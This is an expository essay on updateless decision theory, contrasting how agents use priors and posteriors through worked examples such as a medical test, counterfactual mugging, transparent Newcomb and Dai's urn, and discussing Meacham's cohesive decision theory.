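# Updateless Decisions and Posterior Beliefs

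## Two uses of a probability distribution

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anyone or anything able to deliberate and act, should choose when the results are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents as standard, though disputed, the view that an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what it chooses. An updateless agent does not fit this view easily. It uses the probabilities it held before it observed anything to work out the best response to each observation it might make. It then carries out the response it planned for what it observes, even if the new information makes some other action look better. Wei Dai, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, proposed the best-known theory of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

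A common reaction to updateless agents is that they must be ignoring their evidence, or must have no beliefs about their current situation. An agent like that would struggle with tasks as simple as crossing a road. Whether updateless agents are like that depends on what we think an agent's probabilities are for.

### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a parcel will arrive today has a credence of 0.8 that it will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person's credences over a full list of rival possibilities should be non-negative and add up to 1. Numbers that meet this condition form a probability distribution.

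Suppose 1 per cent of a population has a certain disease, and a doctor knows nothing about her next patient except that he comes from this population. Her credence that he has the disease should be 0.01. This is her prior, the distribution she holds before making an observation. Her observation will be the result of a test that is positive for 90 per cent of people with the disease and 5 per cent of people without it.

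Now picture 10,000 such patients. A hundred of them are ill, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy ones, 495 test positive as well. That makes 585 positive results, and only 90 of them belong to people who are ill. A doctor who sees a positive result should therefore move her credence from 1 per cent to about 15.4 per cent, which is a large move, though smaller than many people expect from a test that catches nine cases in ten. The new figure is her posterior: the prior conditioned on what she has observed. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given",

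P(ill | positive) = P(ill and positive) / P(positive) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

By the same arithmetic, 10 of the 9,415 people who test negative are ill, or about 0.1 per cent. Conditionalization is the rule that new credences should equal old credences conditional on the evidence. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry limits the rule to cases where the evidence is everything the person has learned and its prior probability is greater than zero, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

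Bayesians normally use "updating" to mean conditionalization, which is a rule about belief, not choice. The doctor could apply it and write 15.4 per cent in her notes without deciding what to do.

### Ranking actions and ranking policies

To decide whether to treat a patient, she also needs a measure of how good each outcome is, which decision theorists call utility. Suppose the benefit of treatment is 100 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and its drawbacks subtract 10 in either case. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

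After a positive test result, the expected value of treatment depends on which probability the doctor uses. With her posterior, it is 0.154 × 100 − 10, or about +5.4, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If she used her prior instead, she would get 0.01 × 100 − 10 = −9 and send the patient away untreated. People who suspect updateless agents of ignoring evidence often have something like this second calculation in mind.

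An updateless agent ranks policies, which are functions that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the term "policy selection" for any decision theory that compares such functions instead of single actions. A doctor who must choose between two actions after seeing one of two possible test results has four policies. She can calculate the expected utility of each one under her prior, before any patient has taken the test.

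| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Treat only if positive | 0.009 × 100 − 0.0585 × 10 = 0.315 |
| Never treat | 0 |
| Always treat | 0.01 × 100 − 10 = −9 |
| Treat only if negative | 0.001 × 100 − 0.9415 × 10 = −9.315 |

The policy in the top line benefits the 0.9 per cent of patients who are both ill and positive, but it incurs the cost of treatment for all 5.85 per cent who test positive. The net gain is only 0.315 per patient, but it is the highest in the table. An updateless doctor therefore rejects "never treat" and "always treat", which ignore the test, and treats only when the result is positive.

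An updateful doctor, who waits for the result and then ranks actions by her posterior, makes the same choices. She treats after a positive result, because +5.4 is more than 0, and doesn't treat after a negative one, because treatment would then have a value of about −9.9. Multiplying 5.4 by the 0.0585 chance of a positive result gives 0.315, the value of the best policy under the prior. The two methods agree because the prior value of a policy here is the sum of the posterior values of its actions, each weighted by the chance of the result that triggers it. Choosing the best action for each result therefore gives the best policy overall. This holds because treating a patient who tests positive changes nothing for patients who test negative.

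When an agent's responses have to fit together, it has a reason to compare whole policies, not just single responses. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that evaluates only its response to heads may expect its simulated self to take the $10, and so take the $10 too. An agent that compares complete policies sees that taking the $20 either way is the best of the four and follows it.

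*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, cautions that choosing a policy in advance makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. A doctor using a test with two possible results can do that, but for agents that face more varied situations it is an idealization.

### Two questions for one agent

The doctor has used probabilities for two separable purposes. One is to judge what is going on, such as whether this patient is ill, whether the next test will agree with this one, or how many beds the ward will need tonight. Her posterior gives her best answer to these questions. The other is to rank her options, and the distribution she uses for this is her standpoint of evaluation. Updateful evaluation takes the posterior as the standpoint and ranks the actions now available. Updateless evaluation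 keeps the prior as the standpoint, even after the observation, and ranks policies.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the contrast in a line of notation. Decision theories differ over how to connect an option with its results (by what it causes, say, or by what it is evidence for), but if one leaves that quarrel aside, an updateful theory computes

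E[U | action, observation]

and an updateless theory computes

E[U | policy],

where E[U | …] stands for expected utility given whatever follows the bar. The observation has dropped out of the second formula. It has dropped out of a calculation of expected utility, however, and the formula leaves open what the agent believes while it performs the calculation, or afterwards.

### Counterfactual mugging

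The standpoint makes no difference to what anyone does in the medical case, but it does in a puzzle from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and tells you that the coin landed tails, so you must decide whether to pay.

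Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. You had no warning and no chance to commit yourself beforehand. The deal will never be offered again, so a reputation for paying is worthless. He also asked readers to suppose that the coin was almost certain to land as it did, so that no one could justify paying by pointing to a parallel world where it landed the other way.

From the standpoint of the prior, with the coin still in the air, a person who pays when asked can expect

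0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950,

while a person who refuses can expect nothing in either case. From the standpoint of the posterior the coin has landed tails with certainty, the $10,000 is out of reach, and paying is worth −$100 against 0 for refusing. Neither calculation contains a mistake, and the two disagree about what to do.

The disagreement comes from effects between branches, where a branch is the set of possible histories in which you make a given observation. Paying costs you $100 in the tails branch, but your disposition to pay there earns you $10,000 in the heads branch, where nobody asks you for anything. This is an off-branch effect, meaning a difference that an action chosen for one observation makes to payoffs in branches where you do not make that observation. The medical test had no such effects. In the mugging, the off-branch effect is a hundred times the cost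 of paying, but a person who evaluates by the posterior gives it no weight.

The puzzle also works with a fallible predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, the policy of paying is worth $5,000*q* − $50 under the prior, and the policy of refusing is worth $5,000(1 − *q*), since Omega will sometimes reward a refuser by mistake. Paying is worth more when *q* exceeds 0.505, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

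A person who would sign up for the deal in advance but later refuse to pay violates dynamic consistency, the requirement that choices made after learning something follow the plan preferred before learning it. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two leading decision theories both violate this requirement: causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for. An agent that follows either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked early enough, but will refuse once it knows that the coin landed tails.

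An agent that ranks policies will not necessarily pay. If it still conditions on the coin having landed tails, "pay when asked" scores −$100 and "refuse when asked" scores 0, so the agent refuses. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that acting as one would have committed oneself to act requires both ranking policies instead of actions and not conditioning that ranking on the observation. They therefore prefer the word "updateless" to "policy selection".

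Updateless evaluation can also favour keeping one's money. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial trading agent and has written a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires over $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent that evaluates by its posterior pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and therefore releases the virus, but would not release it if the agent's policy were to refuse.

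The person who pays Omega can still be completely certain that the coin landed tails. In fact, she has to know how it landed, because her policy is to pay *when asked*, and if she could not tell the branch in which Omega asks from the one in which it pays her, she would not know when to pay.

### Where the confusion comes from

The name "updateless" is partly responsible for the confusion, since a reader who sees it without an explanation is likely to think it means an agent that never updates. Dai's original proposal didn't use the name, which came later. He remarked in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that his procedure does not carry out Bayesian updating explicitly. Soares and Fallenstein explain that agents of this kind are updateless because they "pick a policy before they update on their observations". On that reading, the agent still updates, but later than usual.

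Reference works have encouraged the reading that updateless agents do not update their beliefs. In *Updateless decision theories*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum that he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that such theories maximize over policies "instead of using their sense inputs to update their beliefs". Arbital's entry of the same title uses the same wording. Taken alone, the phrase means that the agent does not update, but the sentence continues "and then selecting actions using the updated model". The full sentence describes the theories as replacing a procedure in which the agent first revises its beliefs and then chooses by the revised beliefs, and an agent can give up that procedure by giving up only the second step. The entry adds that the two approaches yield identical policies in normal problems, which would be a strange claim about agents that took no account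 of what they saw.

The same slide occurs in technical writing. MacDermott and colleagues introduce one version of the idea as "not performing a Bayesian update on your beliefs after making an observation", but the definition they use a few lines later concerns which variables go into the expected utility calculation. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts agents that choose the best policy by their "prior beliefs" with agents that choose the best action by their "posterior beliefs". This correctly describes the standpoint from which each agent evaluates its options, but the word "beliefs" suggests that the updateless agent still thinks the coin might be in the air.

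In forum discussions, some participants have asserted more bluntly, as if it were common ground, that Bayesian updating is the wrong thing to do in counterfactual mugging. Others have objected that any error must lie in what the agent does with the update. Both camps can agree that someone who ranks actions by the posterior will refuse to pay Omega. Much of their argument is about whether the word "updating" covers that ranking.

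An exchange in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* shows how the word "updateless" can mislead a careful reader. One commenter had invented No-mega, a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega and nothing to people who would pay. Another commenter took the theory to say, in essence, that you set a policy now and it is "NEVER UPDATED". He found this obviously wrong, because he saw no reason for someone who has actually met Omega to keep hedging against No-mega. The reply was that updatelessness does not stop anyone from doing different things in different circumstances ("That's not what 'updateless' means."). The objector then realized he had wrongly assumed that his answer to Omega could matter only in worlds where Omega exists, when No-mega's payment depends on that answer too.

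With the slip corrected, the hedging is sensible on updateless terms. If the prior chance of meeting No-mega is *p*, and the agent otherwise meets Omega, then paying is the better policy when (1 − *p*) × $4,950 exceeds *p* × $10,000, that is, when *p* is below about 33 per cent. An agent who is face to face with Omega can be certain that this is not No-mega, but the chance of No-mega still counts in her ranking of policies, because she ranks them using the distribution she had before either of them turned up.

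### Three claims in one word

To call an agent updateless, then, may be to make any of several claims, and they are not equally good.

Updateless agents, as theorists define them, do not ignore their observations, and the medical test is enough to show this. In McAllister's formal version, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the algorithm first finds the function from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, without using any input. When an input arrives, the algorithm returns the output that this function assigns to it, so different inputs can produce different outputs. In choosing its policy, the agent also decides how much an action should depend on a piece of information. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, treats this as a trade-off, since more dependence lets an agent respond correctly in some situations but lets someone else exploit it in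 others. He denies that the problem is one of being "scared of information".

A different claim is that the agent has no posterior, which the definition neither implies nor rules out. McAllister observes that an algorithm that remembers its best function need not calculate any more expected utilities, so a machine could in principle act on a stored table and never represent the probability that a patient is ill or that a coin landed tails. But anyone with a prior has what is needed to compute a posterior for any observation with nonzero prior probability, and the theory does not forbid computing it. Real agents cannot store a table for every possible life, so they would often need to work out their situation before they could tell which part of their policy applied.

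The claim may instead be that the agent has a posterior but does not use it to rank its options. This is at least coherent. The person who tells Omega "tails" and pays has an accurate current belief about the coin, but chooses using a distribution in which the coin is still fair. People who understand the definitions still disagree about whether that combination is reasonable and whether the belief serves any purpose for her.

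One position is that updateless agents form ordinary posteriors by conditionalization and use them for prediction, but rank their policies by the prior. A rival position is that an updateless agent needs only a prior, and that a posterior adds nothing to the account of its choices. Some who hold this position read the prior's probabilities as degrees of caring about possible worlds. A third position, opposed to both, is that the rational act is the one that is best given the agent's current beliefs. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a closely related theory, defends this position even for problems in which most people who choose rationally end up with less money.

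## The view that updateless agents keep ordinary posteriors

On the most conciliatory of the three positions, an updateless agent uses its posterior to make predictions and its prior to rank policies. The case for this position starts with algebra that shows when the two distributions can lead to different choices.

### When the two standpoints agree

Write π for a policy and π(x) for the action that it assigns to an observation x. The expected utility of the policy under the prior is

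V(π) = Σₓ P(x | π) × E[U | x, π],

where Σₓ means "add up over every observation x that the agent might make". Each term takes the chance that an agent with this policy observes x and multiplies it by the expected utility of what follows. That much is bookkeeping, and it holds for any problem.

Now make two assumptions. One is that the policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is, so that P(x | π) is just P(x). The other is that once the agent has observed x, its expected utility depends only on what it does about x, and not on what it would have done had it observed something else. The sum becomes

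V(π) = Σₓ P(x) × E[U | x, π(x)].

Each entry of the policy now appears in only one term, so the agent can choose the entries one at a time. Within the term for x, P(x) is a positive factor that multiplies the value of every available action, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The agent therefore only has to compare E[U | x, a] across actions a, which is the comparison an updateful agent makes after observing x. The two agents pick the same actions, except perhaps where actions tie.

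The doctor's two methods gave the same answer because her problem meets both assumptions. Yudkowsky expects updateless and updateful agents to end up with identical policies in "normal problems", which presumably meet both assumptions too. The argument also needs P(x) > 0, since otherwise the term for x is zero whatever the agent does at x.

Economists rely on this agreement. Hanany and Klibanoff write that for people who maximize expected utility, Bayesian updating implies dynamic consistency, and that dynamic consistency is the main justification for such updating. They add that economists usually treat a multistage problem as if the agent made one choice at the outset and stuck to it.

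That justification supports ranking actions by the posterior because doing so carries out the plan that the prior favoured. It gives no support in cases like counterfactual mugging, where ranking by the posterior undermines the plan. This doesn't mean that the agent should go on believing the coin might be in the air, since there are other reasons to conditionalize, such as the accuracy of the resulting predictions.

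### Two ways the agreement breaks down

Counterfactual mugging violates the assumption about payoffs. The coin is fair whatever the agent's policy, but the agent's payoff after heads depends on what it would have done after tails.

Transparent Newcomb, a variant of Newcomb's problem, violates the assumption about probabilities. In the original problem, you face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one, and a reliable predictor has put the million in only if it predicted that you would take only the opaque box. In transparent Newcomb, you can see into both boxes before you choose. MacDermott and colleagues use a version in which the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and fills the million-dollar box if and only if it predicts that you would take only that box *upon seeing it full*.

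If you see the million and decide by your posterior, you are choosing between a certain $1,001,000 and a certain $1,000,000, so you take both boxes. Under the prior, your four policies compare as follows.

| If the big box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | 99% | $990,000 |
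| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | 1% | $10,010 |

There is no off-branch effect here, because what you get when the box is full depends only on what you do when it is full, and likewise when it is empty. The policy matters because it changes the probability that the box is full. Someone who switches from always taking both boxes to the policy in the top line raises that probability by 98 percentage points, and a full box is then worth $999,000 more to them than an empty one, so they gain $979,020 on average. They also leave behind $1,000 in the 1 per cent of cases where the box would have been full anyway, which costs them $10 on average. P(x) can't cancel here because it differs between options.

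Problems of this kind need careful wording. If the predictor predicted your choice itself, an agent who took one box exactly when the million was missing would prove it wrong every time. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, excludes agents with such dispositions. MacDermott and colleagues let the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule (in this case, its response to one particular observation), so such an agent can't falsify it.

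Transparent Newcomb also shows that a posterior can depend on the agent's own policy, which the doctor's did not. Suppose you see a full box and wonder whether the predictor has made a mistake. A full box means the predictor expected you to take it alone, so the probability of a mistake, given what you see, is 0 if that is your policy and 1 if your policy is to take both boxes. Someone who has settled on a policy can condition on it as well as on the observation, and she then has an ordinary posterior. While she is still choosing, she has one posterior for each policy.

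### What the prior still has to supply

Go back to problems like the mugging, in which a policy can't change the chance of an observation but can change the payoffs elsewhere. Suppose the agent has observed x, holds its responses to all other observations fixed, and asks what to do now. If it does a, the prior value of its whole policy is

P(x) × E[U | x, a] + Σ P(y) × E[U | y, a at x].

The sum runs over every other observation y, and "a at x" is a reminder that the payoff after y may depend on what the agent would have done after x. Dividing by P(x) changes the scale but not the order, and it gives each action the score

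E[U | x, a] + Σ (P(y) / P(x)) × E[U | y, a at x].

The part before the plus sign is posterior expected utility. The rest adds in the payoffs from the other branches, each weighted by how probable that branch was beforehand relative to the one the agent is in. For the person facing Omega after tails, paying scores

−100 + (0.5 / 0.5) × 10,000 = 9,900,

and refusing scores 0. The 9,900 is the prior value of the policy, 4,950, divided by the 0.5 chance of tails.

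The weights make more of a difference if the coin isn't fair. If she had thought tails only 1 per cent likely, the heads branch would count 99 times as much as her own, and paying would score −100 + 99 × 10,000 = 989,900. If she had thought tails 99 per cent likely, paying would score about +1. Above 100/101, which is only slightly higher, she should keep her $100 whether or not she is updateless. These are her own probabilities before the toss. Nesov supposes that the coin itself was almost bound to land as it did, but someone who can't tell which way it was bound to land still starts from a half.

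A person who has kept only her posterior can't work out this score. After tails, she gives heads a probability of 0 whether her prior for heads was a half or a hundredth, so she can't recover the ratio she needs from the 0. An updateless agent that overwrote its prior whenever it learned something could no longer rank its policies, so it must keep the prior. It may still form the posterior, which supplies everything before the plus sign.

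*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, a post about a later variant of the theory, divides up the value of an action similarly. It has separate sets of terms for the effects of acting now on the future, on the past, and on different branches, plus a correction for an earlier self who expected the later one to go predictably wrong. The terms for different branches correspond to the off-branch payoffs in the score above. Transparent Newcomb seems to belong with the effects on the past, since your choice bears on a prediction the predictor has already made.

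Scoring one response at a time may not single out the best policy. In the earlier coin game with matching choices, if the agent plans to take $10 after tails, then taking $10 after heads scores 10 + 10 = 20 and taking $20 scores 0. The policy of taking $10 after either result passes this test at every entry, as does the best policy.

### A bet inside one branch

If updateless agents treated the coin as undecided, they would turn down good bets. Suppose the agent sees the coin land tails, and a bystander then offers a ticket that costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. He would have offered nothing after heads, and he neither knows nor cares what the agent's policy is. In an isolated bet like this one, someone who doesn't respond to the agent's policy offers and settles the bet entirely within the branch the agent has observed.

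Under the prior, the policy of buying the ticket when offered it is worth

0.5 × ($1 − $0.60) + 0.5 × $0 = +$0.20,

and the policy of declining is worth nothing, so the updateless agent buys. An agent that ignored the coin would reckon 0.5 × $1 − $0.60 = −$0.10 and pass up a certain 40 cents. Both calculations contain the same half. The updateless agent applies it to the price as well as the prize, because she only ever pays for the ticket in the branch where the bystander is selling it. The agent that ignores the coin expects to pay for certain and to win half the time.

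The updateless agent buys the ticket and also pays Omega. Under the prior, doing both is worth $4,950.20, only paying Omega is worth $4,950, only buying the ticket is worth 20 cents, and doing neither is worth nothing. An updateful agent would buy the ticket but refuse to pay Omega. The two agents agree about how the coin landed and about buying the ticket. They disagree only about whether to pay Omega, whose own payment depends on the agent's policy.

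She would go on buying the ticket at any price below $1. More generally, suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event E occurs, and a seller offers it at price c only after the agent has observed x. The policy of buying is then worth

P(x) × (P(E | x) − c),

which is positive exactly when c is below P(E | x), the posterior probability of E. The updateless version of the doctor would pay up to about 15 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if her positive patient is ill, just as her updateful colleague would. How far prices like these reveal a belief is a further question, but an agent that paid them could hardly have missed the test result.

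### Dai's algorithm and the urn

Dai's original algorithm, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, already works this way. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and identifies its proposal with what people later called UDT1. Dai describes an AI's decision algorithm, S, which takes an input string X containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data and returns an output string Y. He treats the physical world as a program that calls S as a subroutine. Since the AI may not know which program that is, it has a list of programs it cares about. For each possible Y, it estimates how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It makes these estimates with a "mathematical intuition" module, and Dai leaves open how to build one.

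This procedure never conditions on X. Some of the programs neither call S with X nor depend on the answer indirectly. Dai writes that the algorithm can ignore them, with "no need to set the probabilities of those programs to 0 and renormalize".

Conditionalizing on an observation x sets the probabilities of the branches inconsistent with x to 0 and renormalizes the rest. Renormalizing divides the remaining probabilities by P(x), which doesn't change the ranking of actions. Setting the other branches to 0 removes their terms from the expected utility sum. In an ordinary problem, those terms are the same for every action, so removing them doesn't change the ranking either, and an algorithm that skips both steps loses nothing. In counterfactual mugging, however, the removed term contains the $10,000, so the algorithm gains by keeping it.

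In Dai's version of the mugging, the AI starts with $100, and Omega asks for the money after heads rather than tails. In the program for tails, Omega predicts what S would return on the input "heads", so the output of S matters there even though the AI never receives that input. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that gives up the money ends with an average balance of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, while an AI that keeps it ends with $100.

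In his next example, "Return of Bayes", the same algorithm has to make predictions. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one by one, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the ball will be red. If the ball is red, the AI scores the base-2 logarithm of that probability, and if it is white, the logarithm of one minus that probability. A perfect prediction scores 0, a prediction of 0.5 scores −1 either way, and a certain but wrong prediction scores negative infinity. The AI's goal is to maximize its average total score over all possible orders of the balls.

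Here the observation x is the history of draws so far. What the AI states after one history changes neither the balls still to come nor its score after any other history, so the problem meets both assumptions for agreement. If red has probability p after a given history, stating q contributes

P(history) × [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

to the expected total, and this is highest when q equals p. The best policy under the prior is therefore to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is the posterior probability of red.

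In the sample run that Dai prints, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then white three times. The AI's probability for red starts at 0.5, drops to 0.44 and then 0.375 as the first two reds appear, climbs back to 0.5 after two whites, and reaches 0 when the last red has gone. Its total score is about −7.98. The score would be the same for any order of draws, because the probabilities the AI gives to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252, the chance of any particular sequence of colours. An AI that ignored the draws and always assigned 0.5 would score −10.

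Dai claims the example shows that his theory can "reproduce the effect of Bayesian reasoning when the situation calls for it". He also describes a cruder method, in which the AI generates random functions from histories to predictions and computes the average score of each. After many tries, it has probably found one close to the best. Such an AI would state nearly correct posteriors without deriving any of them.

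The urn is good evidence that updateless agents can track what they have seen, but weaker evidence that they have beliefs about it, because the AI states the posterior in response to a scoring rule that rewards it for doing so. If the rule instead scored the AI by the probability it had given to the colour drawn, its best policy would be to give red a probability of 1 when red was more likely and 0 when white was, though it would still have to track which was more likely.

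### Cohesive decision theory

The following year, the philosopher Meacham published a paper proposing cohesive decision theory, which is closely related to Dai's theory. He was answering philosophers who excuse standard decision theory when the only people it leads into disaster are those who can't bind themselves. He wanted to show that a different rule would keep such people out of disaster.

It ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem, as Meacham defines it, consists of the agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

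Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

which adds up over the possible worlds w. Here ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder. Read as "given that she follows", it makes the theory evidential, and a causal kind of supposition in its place makes the theory causal. The agent should perform whichever act the best strategy assigns to the problem she is in. That is what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, though Meacham stresses that she needs no willpower or foresight, and need not have made any earlier resolution.

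An agent who follows cohesive decision theory evaluates strategies with her initial credences, but each strategy takes her current credences as an input. Meacham insists in a footnote that cohesive decision theories do take account of what the agent has learned. Her current credences do not affect which strategy ranks highest, but they do affect which act that strategy recommends. This is almost exactly the conciliatory position, on which the agent uses her prior to choose a strategy and her posterior to determine which line of it applies.

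Several people had asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she could do what seems reasonable by her current ones. He replies in the same footnote that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. As for why anyone should accept the theory, Meacham answers that we are justified in accepting it to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

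This defence works, but it depends entirely on intuitions about cases, and Meacham concedes that some of those intuitions go against him. Under the evidential version of his theory, someone who sees that both boxes are full should still leave the thousand dollars. Under his theories, an alcoholic should also go to a bar whose atmosphere she likes, even though she believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The strategy of going and not drinking ranks above staying at home because the ranking assumes that she will stick to the strategy.

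In that case, she goes to the bar because she evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it, so her useful prediction that she will drink has no influence on her choice. This looks awkward for anyone who wants to keep prediction and evaluation separate, but the prior doesn't cause the problem. She would still go to the bar if she ranked strategies by her posterior under the same assumption.

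Meacham also gives a reason to think that standard theories can go wrong even when an agent's beliefs are not at fault. He considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, keep the same utilities and follow their decision rule. Even for them, evidential decision theory fails to recommend itself in transparent Newcomb. Beforehand, such an agent rates a rule of always taking just the one box above her own rule. She can foresee that she will update her beliefs correctly, rank acts by those updated beliefs, take both boxes and probably leave with $1,000 instead of a much larger sum.

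It is less clear which credences count as the initial ones. Meacham thinks it arbitrary to use the first credences that the agent ever had, and prefers "ur-priors", the credences that she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. He also offers a version for agents who aren't sure what their initial credences were. They use their current utilities, and average a strategy's value over the initial credences that they now think they might have had. Suppose someone facing Omega is 70 per cent sure that she began by thinking the coin fair, and 30 per cent sure that she began 99.9 per cent confident of tails. The strategy of paying is worth $4,950 by the first set of credences and −$89.90 by the second, so she values it at about $3,438. An agent like her needs her present beliefs to weight the initial credences by which she evaluates strategies.

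MacDermott and colleagues cite both Meacham and Dai and regard their proposals as almost the same idea. However, Dai's algorithm takes in raw memories and sensory data, while Meacham's strategies take in credences, so Meacham's agent must have a posterior before she can act and Dai's need not. To connect a choice with its results, Dai traces what follows logically from an algorithm returning a certain output, including what follows in any other program that computes the same thing. Meacham uses only conditional probability or causal supposition.

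### Sorting decision theories by how they use observations

MacDermott and colleagues separate these two matters by classifying decision theories along two axes. The first axis is how a theory connects options with results, which can be evidential, causal or functional. Functional theories suppose an intervention that changes the output of every copy of the agent's algorithm at once. The second axis runs from updateful to updateless, and together the two axes yield six theories.

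The table gives their verdicts on three problems, two of which have already been described. In the other, the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
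| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Transparent Newcomb is the only one of the three problems in which every updateful theory gives one answer and every updateless theory gives the other, and the only one in which the agent observes anything relevant before choosing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, being updateless does not change what any of the theories recommends. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the question of updatelessness can arise only where agents choose policies that are conditional on something.

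The two causal theories nevertheless differ on the original Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing to update on, because an updateless theory, besides not conditioning on the observation, evaluates the agent's whole decision rule instead of the single act. The predictor responds to the rule, so a causal theorist counts the million as an effect if she imagines intervening on her rule, but not if she imagines intervening only on her act.

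Meacham's theory belongs in the updateless evidential row or the updateless causal row, depending on how one reads the colon in its formula. The classification doesn't depend on an agent's beliefs about its current situation. In transparent Newcomb, agents from all six rows can be certain that the big box is full, and agents from three of those rows still leave the $1,000 behind.

### Whether the posterior is required

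Meacham's agent needs a posterior because her strategies take credences as inputs. Meacham could instead have let strategies take evidence as inputs, as Dai in effect did. An agent acting on a stored table would then need no posterior.

An agent without a table has to work out its response when the observation arrives. It can do this without fully calculating the posterior, even though the score for each action includes a posterior expected utility. In the doctor example, 585 of the 10,000 imagined patients test positive. Treating those 585 brings 90 × 100 in benefits and 585 × 10 in drawbacks, a gain of 3,150, so the doctor should treat them. She doesn't need to divide 90 by 585, the step that would give her the posterior.

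She does, however, need to know that a positive result comes from 90 ill patients and 495 healthy ones. That ratio is the unnormalized posterior, and if she gets it badly wrong she will make the wrong decision. An updateless agent that works out its responses as it goes therefore needs the relative weights of the possibilities within the branch it has observed. Those weights were already in the prior, as someone who thinks a prior is enough can fairly reply, but the agent still has to use its observation to find out which of them now apply. Dividing those weights by their sum then gives a posterior.

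An updateless agent can often use that division for purposes other than making its own choices. If a colleague asks an updateless doctor how likely this patient is to be ill, the correct answer is 90 out of 585, and answering 90 out of 10,000 would misinform him.

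## The view that a prior is all an updateless agent needs

Someone who thinks a prior is enough can explain the updateless doctor's answer to her colleague, "90 out of 585", without the belief about her patient that it seems to state. Answering a colleague is an action, and her policy has an entry for the case in which the test is positive and a colleague asks about it. If she wants him to be well informed, the entry that scores best under her prior is "90 out of 585". She gives that answer because her policy assigns it to what she has observed, whether or not she also holds a credence of 15.4 per cent.

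On this view, the agent uses an observation only to look up an entry in a policy it has already ranked, much as one uses the date to find a line in a tide table. It never has to renormalize to make its choice. Even an agent that works out its responses late can use the unnormalized weights in its prior, as the doctor could.

The best argument for the position is simplicity. If one distribution accounts for everything an agent does, including everything it says when people ask for its opinion, then a second distribution is unnecessary. The prior is also more convenient in problems like transparent Newcomb, where an agent who is still choosing has a different posterior for each policy. The agent can evaluate every policy with a single prior over how the predictor behaves.

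### Probability as a measure of caring

A theory in which an agent never revises its prior must explain what the probabilities in that prior mean. The person who pays Omega after seeing tails still gives heads a weight of one half. That weight is plainly wrong if it represents her belief about how the coin landed.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai compares four accounts of the weights that people put on possible worlds, meaning complete ways that history might go. The first, which he takes to be mainstream, says that only one possible world is real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. The second says that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one we are in. The third says that worlds are real to different degrees and that probabilities measure the degree. The fourth, which Dai leans towards, says that all possible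 worlds are real and that an agent's probabilities, including its prior, measure how much it cares about each world rather than what it believes.

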